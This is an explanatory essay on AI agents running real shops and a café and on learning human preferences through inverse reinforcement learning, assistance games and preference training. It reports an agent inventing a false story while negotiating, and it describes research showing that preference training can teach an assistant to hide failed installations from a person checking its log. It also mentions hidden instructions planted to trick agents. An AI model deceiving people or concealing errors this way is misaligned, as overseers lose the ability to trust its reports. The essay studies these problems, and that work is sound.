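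Many of Luna's mistakes were about quantities and schedules. It kept ordering candles in every size and scent. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, and later mistakes closed the shop for several days. The shop has no price tags, so customers have to pick up a phone and ask Luna for prices. An SFGate reporter who tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soft drink, first had to convince Luna that he hadn't asked for a lollipop.

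In August Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written the attendance policy but needed a reminder that it existed. Few managers would have kept the worker on longer, but employees can't rely on rules that their employer loses track of. A worker who was late twice could get no warning, or one under a different policy that Luna had written since.

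The shop has lost money from the start. Early on, it was down about $13,000, and Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn around $500 a day to break even. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna told visitors the shop would be profitable within three months, which its founders considered unlikely. In September, screens in the shop showed that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000.

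The real loss may be larger than the $40,000 drop. Rent is $7,500 a month, so five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves only $2,500 for clerks, painters and stock. Unless the shop sold far more than its visitors describe, the figure on the screens probably leaves out some of the costs.

Luna also had little chance to learn what people wanted. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that two customers had come in during the past hour, and neither had bought anything. If a shop stocks 300 products and sells five things a day, the average product sells about six times a year, and customers who look round and leave don't appear in the sales figures. Walmart could learn from records of a huge number of purchases, but a new shop starts with almost none. Human shopkeepers partly make up for this with a general sense of what people buy as gifts, or by asking customers who are leaving what they wanted.

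### A café that stopped selling food

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, managed it with a budget of just over $21,000. Baristas made and served the coffee. Mona set up electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also messaged the baristas outside working hours, which people in Sweden generally consider bad practice.

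Mona, the AI agent running the coffee shop, did worse at ordering food than at paperwork. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits among Mona's purchases. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks this happened because of the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona no longer had any record of it. If she is right, this is one of the easier failures to fix, because a stock list that the agent has to read before each order would prevent most of these mistakes. Anthropic gave Claudius something similar.

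Other mistakes suggest a deeper problem. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), an account of Andon Labs' own blog post, describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept going off, so it ordered 22.5 kilos of canned ones for the sandwiches. Canned tomatoes keep longer, but people don't generally want them in a fresh sandwich. The baristas began displaying the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

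PBS reported that by May the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the money spent had gone on one-off costs, so it was too early to call the business a failure. By November, those costs were a weaker explanation for its poor results. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that on most days the café makes fewer than 10 sales. On many of those days, running the AI model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

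By then Mona was using a newer model from OpenAI. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of a visit that month, reports that the display case had no pastries. Rubel Ali, a barista there since April, explained that Mona had noticed over the summer that some pastries went unsold and were thrown away. It stopped ordering all pastries and fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left, and some said they wouldn't be back.

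Suppose the café buys 20 buns for $1 each and sells 12 of them for $4 each. It throws eight away and makes $48 − $20 = $28. If it orders 14 and still sells 12, it makes $34. If it orders none, it has no waste but also makes no money. Mona reduced the waste to zero, but waste mattered only because it cost money, and the buns that sold were earning more than the unsold ones cost. Mona had made the same kind of mistake with the canned tomatoes, which solved the spoilage problem but ruined the sandwich.

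The café's sales records couldn't have corrected this, because they don't show demand for buns the café didn't stock. An agent that looked only at purchases would see customers buying coffee and chocolate balls, and might conclude that this was what they liked. Ali knew better because he was standing at the counter. This is the sort of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, but it is easy to put into words and pass on. One message to Mona would have been enough, provided the agent gave it more weight than its own figures. The café has a wall telephone for customers to speak to Mona, but when the visitor went, it only repeated the opening hours.

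This account comes mostly from one barista. The café was already struggling before it stopped selling the pastries, so their absence can't be the only reason it loses money. It's also unclear whether anyone had told Mona what customers were saying. But the mistake happened despite a newer model and seven months of practice.

Responsibility is another unsolved problem. Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. For now, it would probably be Andon Labs, which owns the business. Blame would be harder to assign if AI agents also ran the wholesaler and the delivery company, and each had followed its instructions.

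### Agents that bargained for their users

In both shops, one agent dealt with many people. In December 2025 Anthropic tried a market in which every buyer and seller had an agent (*Project Deal*, 2026). In interviews that took less than ten minutes, Claude asked 69 Anthropic employees which belongings they would sell, what they wanted to buy, what prices they had in mind and how they'd like their agent to bargain. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods, made offers and agreed on prices in a Slack channel without going back to the employees for approval. Afterwards, the employees met and exchanged the goods.

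The agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. People who rated the deals for fairness gave scores close to 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). When Anthropic asked whether they would pay for a service like this, 46% said yes.

One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The choice evidently matched his taste, but someone with one snowboard usually has much less use for a second. A reward function has to account for what a person already has, which a short interview can easily miss. The man would have spotted the problem at once if the agent had asked him before buying. Another agent, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved. The outing went ahead and the story did no harm, but a false claim about someone's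 circumstances could matter a good deal in a job application or a rental contract.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but only one determined which goods people exchanged. In that copy and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The participants didn't know about this difference.

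People with Opus agents made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For items that sold more than once across the four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median item cost $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although some of that gap could reflect different goods.

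Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explains nearly all of the extra money. So a person with a weak agent could not expect to catch up by giving it tougher instructions, at least in a friendly market like this one.

Most people with weaker agents don't seem to have noticed. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Before revealing which of the four markets was real, Anthropic showed people their results from each and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who'd had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

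This evidence is weaker than it looks. If people couldn't tell the difference and ranked the two at random, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would turn up about one time in three. That split would also be unsurprising if, say, 60% of people preferred the Opus results. The stakes were also low. With 186 deals and two people in each, the average participant took part in about five, so a disadvantage of roughly $2.50 a deal comes to around $13. People might pay closer attention if an agent were negotiating their salary. But a salary negotiation happens only once, and they wouldn't see what a better agent would have achieved.

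In an ordinary market, what Dora can buy depends on her income and the prices. If AI agents did everyone's shopping, it would also depend on the quality of her agent, and rich people could presumably afford better ones. That would add to the inequality that critics of markets already object to, and shoppers would find the added inequality hard to see.

For the dispute about planning, *Project Deal* is more interesting than the shops because no central agent collected the 69 interviews or decided who should get the bike. Each agent knew what one person wanted, and prices emerged from bargaining, much as Hayek said they should. This suggests that AI could take over much economic decision-making without a central planner, though this would still depend on each agent knowing what its user wanted.

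However, the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and had no reason to cheat. Anthropic warns that companies might learn to attract AI agents' attention as they now attract people's, or hide instructions in their messages to trick agents into giving away information or money. Someone will probably try, given what the reporters did to the vending machine.

### An unattended factory and a virtual minister

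A factory can need far less human attention than a café. The Japanese company Fanuc has operated a factory since 2001 in which robots build other robots, and it can run for up to 30 days without supervision. Fanuc did this long before today's language models by making the work predictable. The same parts arrive in the same positions, and the robots repeat known movements. Unlike a café, the factory doesn't have to handle unexpected requests from walk-in customers. People still decide which robots to make and how many, and customers decide whether to buy them.

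An AI system's government title does not always reflect its powers. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services from private companies. He said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents through the government's website. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama legally responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it worked.

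Issuing a birth certificate is very different from choosing a company to build a road. Someone who asks for a certificate can see whether the right one arrives. Choosing a builder means deciding how much a lower price matters compared with a better surface, an earlier finish or a good safety record. An AI could score the bids consistently once officials had set those weights, but setting them is most of the political decision. An AI can't pocket a bribe, though a bidder could still bribe the officials who write the criteria or supply the data, and Claudius's customers got what they wanted without paying anyone. To find out how much power such a system had, an outsider would need a list of contracts showing what it recommended and how often officials chose something else.

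### From a café to an economy

All these agents relied on an economy that people ran. Mona bought bread from wholesalers at market prices, and Luna could choose between painters because earlier customers had reviewed them. An AI-run café is like Mises's socialist oasis in this respect. If AI also ran the mills, the wholesalers and the cafés across the street, Mona would have fewer independent prices to use, and its customers might have nowhere else to buy a bun.

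Small businesses also limit the damage an agent's mistakes can do. Andon Labs could put its 6,000 surplus napkins on a shelf. An agent that made the same mistake when ordering blood for every hospital in a country could kill people before anyone corrected it. But the mistake might be less likely in a large system, which would have more people checking it and much better data than a café with ten sales a day. The trials are too small to show which effect would be stronger.

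None of the shops was compared with a similar one run by a person. New cafés often lose money, and an experienced shopkeeper might also have failed to cover rent of $7,500 a month by selling board games and candles. The pastries and the missing staff were clearly mistakes, but the losses alone don't show that Luna or Mona did worse than a human would have done with the same premises and money. It would help to give a human manager and an AI manager the same budget and similar premises, and compare their results after a year.

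The companies that ran the trials also have an interest in how people see them. Anthropic sells the models that most of these agents used. In Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company says it aims to build "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and in September 2026 it announced Pion, a product that lets others hand a business over to AI agents. Both companies have published many embarrassing failures, which makes their accounts more believable. But a story about exploding eggs is also good publicity, and outsiders can't easily tell how often staff quietly stepped in to prevent more serious failures.

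AI companies have released stronger models since most of these trials began. Claudius did much better after its model and tools were changed, but Mona, which ran on a newer model, still emptied its display case. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes with stock and schedules, because that work depends on keeping track of facts. The mistake with the buns is harder to fix, because Mona had the facts about waste but drew the wrong conclusion about what the café was for.

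## The case for learning what people want by watching them

A good café manager knows that lunchtime customers want something to eat, even though her contract doesn't say so. Mona, the AI agent that ran the Stockholm café, cut waste by no longer ordering pastries. The owners could have added a line about lunch to its instructions, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

Any written list of what people want will leave things out, and a machine that follows the list closely can make the omissions worse. In the bakery with two kinds of loaf, suppose the planner values white bread at 3 and forgets to enter a value for rye. The program will then bake 100 white loaves and no rye, though nobody decided against rye. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans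 up dirt. The robot can earn the most by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

A complete list would also have to include trade-offs. Drivers want to arrive quickly, safely and comfortably, but few could say how many seconds a smoother ride is worth. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reference-work entry, explains that engineers often spend a long time adjusting such numbers until the machine behaves as they intended.

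People reveal some of these unwritten wants through what they put effort into. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of Alice, who has an intact vase. Keeping it intact takes effort, so she probably wants it that way. A vase gets dusty without any effort, so dust isn't evidence that she likes it dusty. She might hate the dust but have no time to clean, so this method is better at finding what people protect than what they'd like to change.

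### Why the machine should stay uncertain

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for this approach in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues against building machines that pursue a fixed goal, because people can't state their goals completely and a more capable machine will pursue the wrong goal more effectively. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them mainly from what people do.

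Uncertainty about what people want gives the machine a reason to let them stop it. Suppose a machine that runs a bakery could switch to baking only rye, and estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants this. The change is worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine proposes the change and lets her block it, she will block it if she doesn't want it, so the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that was certain she wanted rye would gain nothing by giving her a veto.

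Owners also make mistakes. If the machine is right with probability *p* and the owner with probability *q*, going ahead is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and asking her is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1). Asking is better whenever *q* is greater than *p*. A machine that was 95% sure would therefore go ahead without asking an owner who was right 90% of the time. That would be reasonable if its confidence were justified, but it might have misunderstood her from the start. The safeguard in Russell's argument protects people only if the machine is no more confident than its evidence justifies.

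### From behaviour to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse problem, in which the machine observes the behaviour and searches for the reward function. According to LessWrong, Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because nobody can see people's reward functions directly. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) presented the first methods for solving it.

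Suppose Dora stands at a corner on her way home. A bakery one minute away sells white bread, and one three minutes away sells rye. She always walks to the rye bakery. An observer who knows the map could work out her reward function like this:

1. Record her policy, which here is to walk to the rye bakery.
2. Propose a value for each outcome, *r* for rye and *w* for white.
3. Calculate what each action would be worth to her. If every minute of delay takes 10% off a reward, white bread is worth 0.9*w* and rye is worth 0.9³ × *r*, or 0.729*r*.
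4. Keep only the values that make her choice at least as good as the alternative. Here 0.729*r* has to be at least 0.9*w*, so rye is worth at least 1.23 times as much as white.

With more corners and more bakeries, the observer would make the same comparison for every action in every situation.

Many reward functions usually pass this test. Rye could be worth twice as much as white or ten times as much. Both could even be worth nothing, since every walk would then be equally good. One way to choose, explained in Martin's lecture slides, is to pick the reward function that puts the observed action furthest ahead of the second-best one. Linear programming can find it, as it found the best mix of loaves. But if values have to lie between 0 and 10, this rule gives rye 10 and white 0, which exaggerates Dora's preference, because she would rather have white bread than none.

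Watching her in another situation helps more. Suppose the rye bakery moves to five minutes away, and she starts buying white. Her choice means that rye's new value, 0.9⁵ × *r* or 0.59*r*, is at most 0.9*w*. Her two choices show that rye is worth between 1.23 and 1.52 times as much to her as white. Her actual values of 10 and 7 give a ratio of 1.43. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that choices in sufficiently different environments can reveal a whole reward function except for a constant, provided people choose in the noisy way described below.

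A machine that only has to copy someone may not need to know what that person values. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that performs almost as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This would be good enough for a machine taking over a baker's job in the same bakery. A planner that moved the bakeries would need to know how customers value bread, because their old routes would no longer show where they would go.

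### People who choose the better option more often

Dora always made the best choice in that example, but real people are less consistent. Most methods therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. If *V* is the value of an option and β is the person's consistency, the chance of choosing each option is proportional to exp(β*V*). For tea and coffee this gives:

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*V*(tea) − *V*(coffee))))

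If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come to choose the better drink almost every time. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain that the formula follows if people perceive each option's value with a particular kind of random error. Researchers used such models to study how people tell sensations apart and choose between forms of transport long before anyone applied them to language models.

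Someone who picks tea over coffee 80% of the time picks it four times as often as coffee. In this model, that ratio equals exp(β × the difference in value), where β measures how consistently the person chooses what they value more. β times the difference is therefore ln 4, or about 1.39, so tea is worth 1.39 more than coffee if β is 1, but only 0.69 more if β is 2. A careless person with a strong preference and a careful person with a weaker one can choose tea equally often.

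For predicting one person's choices, this often doesn't matter. Suppose the same person picks tea over water 90% of the time, so the gap between tea and water is ln 9, or 2.20. Subtracting the gap of 1.39 between tea and coffee leaves 0.81 between coffee and water, so the person should pick coffee over water 69% of the time. An observer can check this prediction without knowing β, and if the real figure is 40%, something is wrong with the model.

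Not knowing how strongly people want things matters much more when a planner has to compare them. If two people each choose tea 80% of the time and only one cup is left, the planner can't tell from their choices who would miss it more. Assuming everyone is equally consistent would settle the question, but the planner would have no evidence for it.

The model is also a crude description of how people behave. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) says that the standard assumptions treat people as noisily optimal and are wrong in most situations. Dora buys white bread three evenings out of five, so if β is 1, the formula puts white ahead by ln 1.5, or 0.41. But on some of those evenings the rye had sold out. An observer who knew which evenings could leave them out, but the evenings when she was just tired would be harder to identify.

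### A shared goal that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, point out two problems with simply watching people. First, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. Second, a person making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she won't stop to show where the spare beans are or explain what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long.

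Their solution is a game for two players, a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. The person knows those preferences, while the robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to help it.

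In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the start, the robot doesn't know θ and treats every value as equally likely.

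Suppose θ is 0.49, which means she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5, use the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.90 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.10 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

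The same numbers show why a robot might ask a question. Suppose the person couldn't make anything first. The robot's best guess would be 50 of each, worth 50. If it asked which item she preferred and she said paperclips, the average θ would rise to 0.75, and 90 paperclips would be worth 67.50. The answer "staples" would help just as much. One question is worth 17.50, so the robot should ask unless the trouble of answering outweighs that gain. Knowing θ exactly would raise the average value only to 67.78, so further questions would hardly be worth her time.

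Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid where some places were worth more than others. In one version, the person went straight to the best place and stayed there. In the other, the person visited several good places to teach the robot where they were. They tested both versions on 500 randomly generated reward functions. Teaching consistently led to lower regret, which measures how much worse the robot's choices were than the best available ones under the person's true reward function.

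The robot learned best when it expected the person to be fairly consistent but not perfect. It couldn't learn from choices it assumed were random, and if it assumed they were perfect, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that would produce the same route. Likewise, if a perfectly consistent tea drinker always picks tea, the gap could be any size. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games, which also let them drop the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the person still taught and the robot treated her actions as teaching.

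The main difficulty in applying the game to a whole society is that it includes only one person. She has no reason to mislead a robot that shares her goal. But if one machine divides flour between two bakeries, each baker can get more by exaggerating her need. The customers who talked Claudius into giving them discounts were also teaching it what they wanted, at the shop's expense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing goals as a topic for later study.

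### Preference training as learning from choices

Preference training, in which a scoring model learns from raters' picks, already uses the tea model at scale. Zeng and colleagues show that the standard method chooses the scores that make the raters' picks most probable under the formula above, with consistency set to 1. If raters prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, the scoring model should score the preferred answer about 1.39 points higher. Only the gap between scores affects the predicted picks, so adding five points to both would make no difference.

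The method is much simpler than an assistance game. The raters judge finished answers, and in the basic version the model doesn't choose which questions they get. The formula also treats disagreement as noise. If 80% of raters always prefer a short answer and 20% always prefer a long one, the scoring model gets the same data as if every rater chose the short answer 80% of the time. It will favour short answers for everyone, including the 20% who always prefer long ones.

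The main advantage of learning from people's comparisons of answers is cost. Zeng and colleagues note that comparisons are usually cheaper to collect than example answers written by experts. They can also train a model to give better answers than the experts wrote, because a rater can recognise a good answer without being able to write one.

### Learning a reward from example answers

Developers often train language models to copy example answers directly. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested whether they could also infer a reward function from the same examples. Despite the title, the examples came from other AI models, mainly GPT-5.1, which wrote separate answers for adults and children.

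Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its topics, and another AI model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. A simple statistical model learns to distinguish the examples from answers by the model being trained. The reward is the statistical model's estimate of how closely an answer resembles the examples. As the model being trained improves, the researchers refit the statistical model to its latest answers.

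They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each trained version's answers with the original's. The trained versions won these shares of the comparisons, leaving out ties:

| Training | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the examples | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Copying, then the learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

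The learned reward therefore added something that copying had missed, though when examples were plentiful, it did worse than copying if used alone. Results on a second small model, Google's Gemma, were less encouraging. Copying followed by the learned reward won 61.8% of comparisons, but copying followed by training on just the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings won 75.9%. A written list of two items therefore did better on Gemma than a reward inferred from behaviour, while the inferred reward did better on Qwen.

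One experiment shows how a reward learned from behaviour can go wrong. The statistical model scored longer answers higher. When the researchers stopped refitting it, Qwen's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the examples averaged 532. The statistical model rated the trained Qwen's answers as more like the examples than the examples themselves, but Qwen's win rate was only 58.1%. With regular refitting, answers stayed at around 648 tokens. Leaving length out of the eight numbers worked nearly as well as regular refitting.

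The researchers could find this fault because they had chosen eight properties they could inspect. That choice also limits the method, which can't learn a want that none of the eight properties captures. Because a single AI judge decided every comparison, some of the gains may reflect its stylistic preferences, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning how people weigh their values

A reward function doesn't explain why someone prefers one outcome to another. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem in two steps. The program first learns what each value means in practice, from comparisons of how much better one course of action is than another by that value. It then infers from someone's behavior how much weight that person gives each value.

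They illustrate this with a driver who cares twice as much about saving time as saving fuel. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, a total of 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6. A motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2, a total of −5.4. The driver takes the slower motorway because the fuel it saves outweighs the extra time. An observer who saw only this trip might wrongly conclude that the driver cares more about fuel.

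In one simulation, firefighters had to balance following good professional practice against saving as many people as possible. The program recovered the weights they gave these two goals to within about 0.002, and over 99% of the time it correctly predicted which of two courses of action a firefighter would prefer. But the simulated firefighters followed the model's assumptions exactly. In the second step, the program also had access to their complete policies, including what they would do in situations that hadn't come up. No observer of real people has that information. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues haven't yet tested this version on real data.

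Even with these advantages, the program got some weights wrong in a second simulation, based on part of Shanghai's road network. It learned to choose the same routes as the simulated drivers. One driver gave comfort a weight of 0.33, travel time 0.67 and fuel zero. The program estimated 0.41, 0.45 and 0.15, yet it predicted the driver's preferences between random pairs of trips 95% of the time. Driving on faster roads in the simulation tended to use less fuel, so the program couldn't fully separate the two. A city that used those weights to choose between a faster road and a cleaner one would wrongly count this driver as someone who cared about fuel.

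## Why behaviour alone does not settle what people want

Suppose Ruth tells her friends that she is dieting, but eats a slice of cake every night. She may want the cake and only say she is dieting because it sounds virtuous. She may want to resist it but fail. Or she may cut a slice out of habit whenever she sits down in front of the television. Her evenings look the same in all three cases, but an AI system that orders her groceries should keep buying cake in the first and stop in the second.

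Inverse reinforcement learning usually deals with this by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. A system that assumes this would infer that Ruth wants the cake, and watching her for another year would only make it more confident.

### Many wants fit the same behaviour

What Ruth does depends on what she wants and on her decision procedure, which is the way she turns wants into actions, mistakes included. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a decision procedure as a function that takes in a reward function (what she wants) and gives back a policy (how she acts). An observer sees the policy and has to work out both the reward function and the decision procedure. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they are 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3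 and −4.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's job as easy as they can. It already knows Ruth's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Several explanations still fit everything she does:

| What Ruth wants | How she decides | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever she does is worth 1, anything else 0 | Perfectly rational: she picks the best option | Keep buying cake |
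| Whatever she does is worth −1, anything else 0 | Perfectly perverse: she picks the worst option | Stop buying cake |
| Nothing matters to her | Indifferent: she follows her routine whatever it is worth | Anything at all |
| To eat less cake | Sensible by day, weak-willed at night | Stop buying cake |

Most people who know Ruth would choose something like the last row. The first three are extreme, and they apply to her whole life. If she locks herself out of her flat, the first row implies she wanted to be locked out.

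The indifferent case also proves the general result. For any policy, some decision procedure produces that policy whatever the reward function is, so Ruth's behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function.

Observing Dora after the rye bakery moved further away helped, but only because the observer had already assumed how she made decisions. Moving Ruth's bakery would not show which row is right, because every row makes the same prediction about what she would do after the move.

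Nobody seriously thinks Ruth is trying to make herself miserable, but an observer can't rule this out just by watching her. It also needs an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable decision, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Their theorem leaves open how many such assumptions a machine would need and whether people would agree on them.

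### How badly a machine could do

A cautious machine might look for a plan that works tolerably well whatever Ruth wants. Regret, the gap between an outcome and the best available one, measures how well this can work.

Suppose the machine decides how often there is cake in the house, and the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. If Ruth likes having cake around, the machine's plan is worth *v* and its regret is 1 − *v*. If she wants the exact opposite, the same plan is worth 1 − *v* and the regret is *v*. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them must be ½ or more, half the largest possible regret.

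A machine that buys cake on 90% of nights has a regret of 0.1 if she likes cake and 0.9 if she doesn't. If it buys cake on half the nights, its regret is 0.5 either way. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive false information about their rewards.

The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a machine would usually do this badly. A machine that was 99% sure Ruth liked cake could buy it every night and have an average regret of only 0.01. But her behaviour fits both possibilities equally well, so that confidence would have to come from an assumption.

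### Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when they draw a curve through a set of points, since infinitely many curves fit. They usually choose a simple one. A machine could likewise choose a simple explanation of Ruth's behaviour, and "she enjoys cake" sounds simpler than "she is trying to make herself miserable and always succeeds".

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation that fits Ruth's behaviour also contains her policy, because a computer can recover the policy by applying the decision procedure to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The extreme explanations come very close to that minimum. The one that treats Ruth as perfectly rational consists of only the policy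 and a short instruction to assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

A sensible explanation of Ruth's behaviour could at best be as short as the extreme ones. It may be shorter than a list of everything she does, since "wants to be healthy but gets tired in the evening" might account for thousands of her actions. But the shortest description of her policy could use the same idea, and the extreme explanations could use that description.

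Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would lose. To describe Ruth sensibly, a program has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each one is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's mistakes would need many such details. People also disagree about what a mistake is. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

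The conjecture isn't needed to show that simplicity can't tell a want from its opposite. Any explanation of a person's behaviour has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour, with both the person's wants and their way of choosing reversed. Writing the mirror image takes two extra minus signs, so the two explanations are almost equally long. All these results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which their favourite explanation was one character long. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

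### People choose according to what they believe

Even a perfectly rational person's wants can be hard to infer if an observer doesn't know what she believes. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet, which ends the hand.

If Alice wants money, she has probably worked out that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. But she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win. If so, his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. These two wants are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same bet. Someone who could see how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell which want she had, but only if they knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

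A related problem arises in preference training, where raters pick the better of two answers, when the raters can't see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an AI assistant that installs software while a person checks its log. If an installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the assistant can hide it. When the log shows nothing, the person can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program.

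Suppose a failure the person knows about is worth −5 to her, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. If she sees nothing in the log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant didn't try, she values what happened at 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2. She therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, although it is worse for her. Training on her choices would teach the assistant to hide errors. In the same way, shoppers who rate a loaf without seeing the kitchen could reward a bakery for hiding its problems.

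Making the person more suspicious can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the person takes this to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long reports that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that, in this kind of setting, when standard preference training leads an assistant away from what the person wants, the assistant must either make its work look better than it is or sacrifice too much to prove that it did well.

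Researchers also tried giving the training procedure exact information about what a simulated person could see and believe. Standard training had failed in all four of their small test cases, and the new version found the best behaviour in three. One of these successes was luck, because the person's choices didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The person may care a lot about the difference, but she can't show that by choosing between two identical logs.

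### What people watch and what they want to watch

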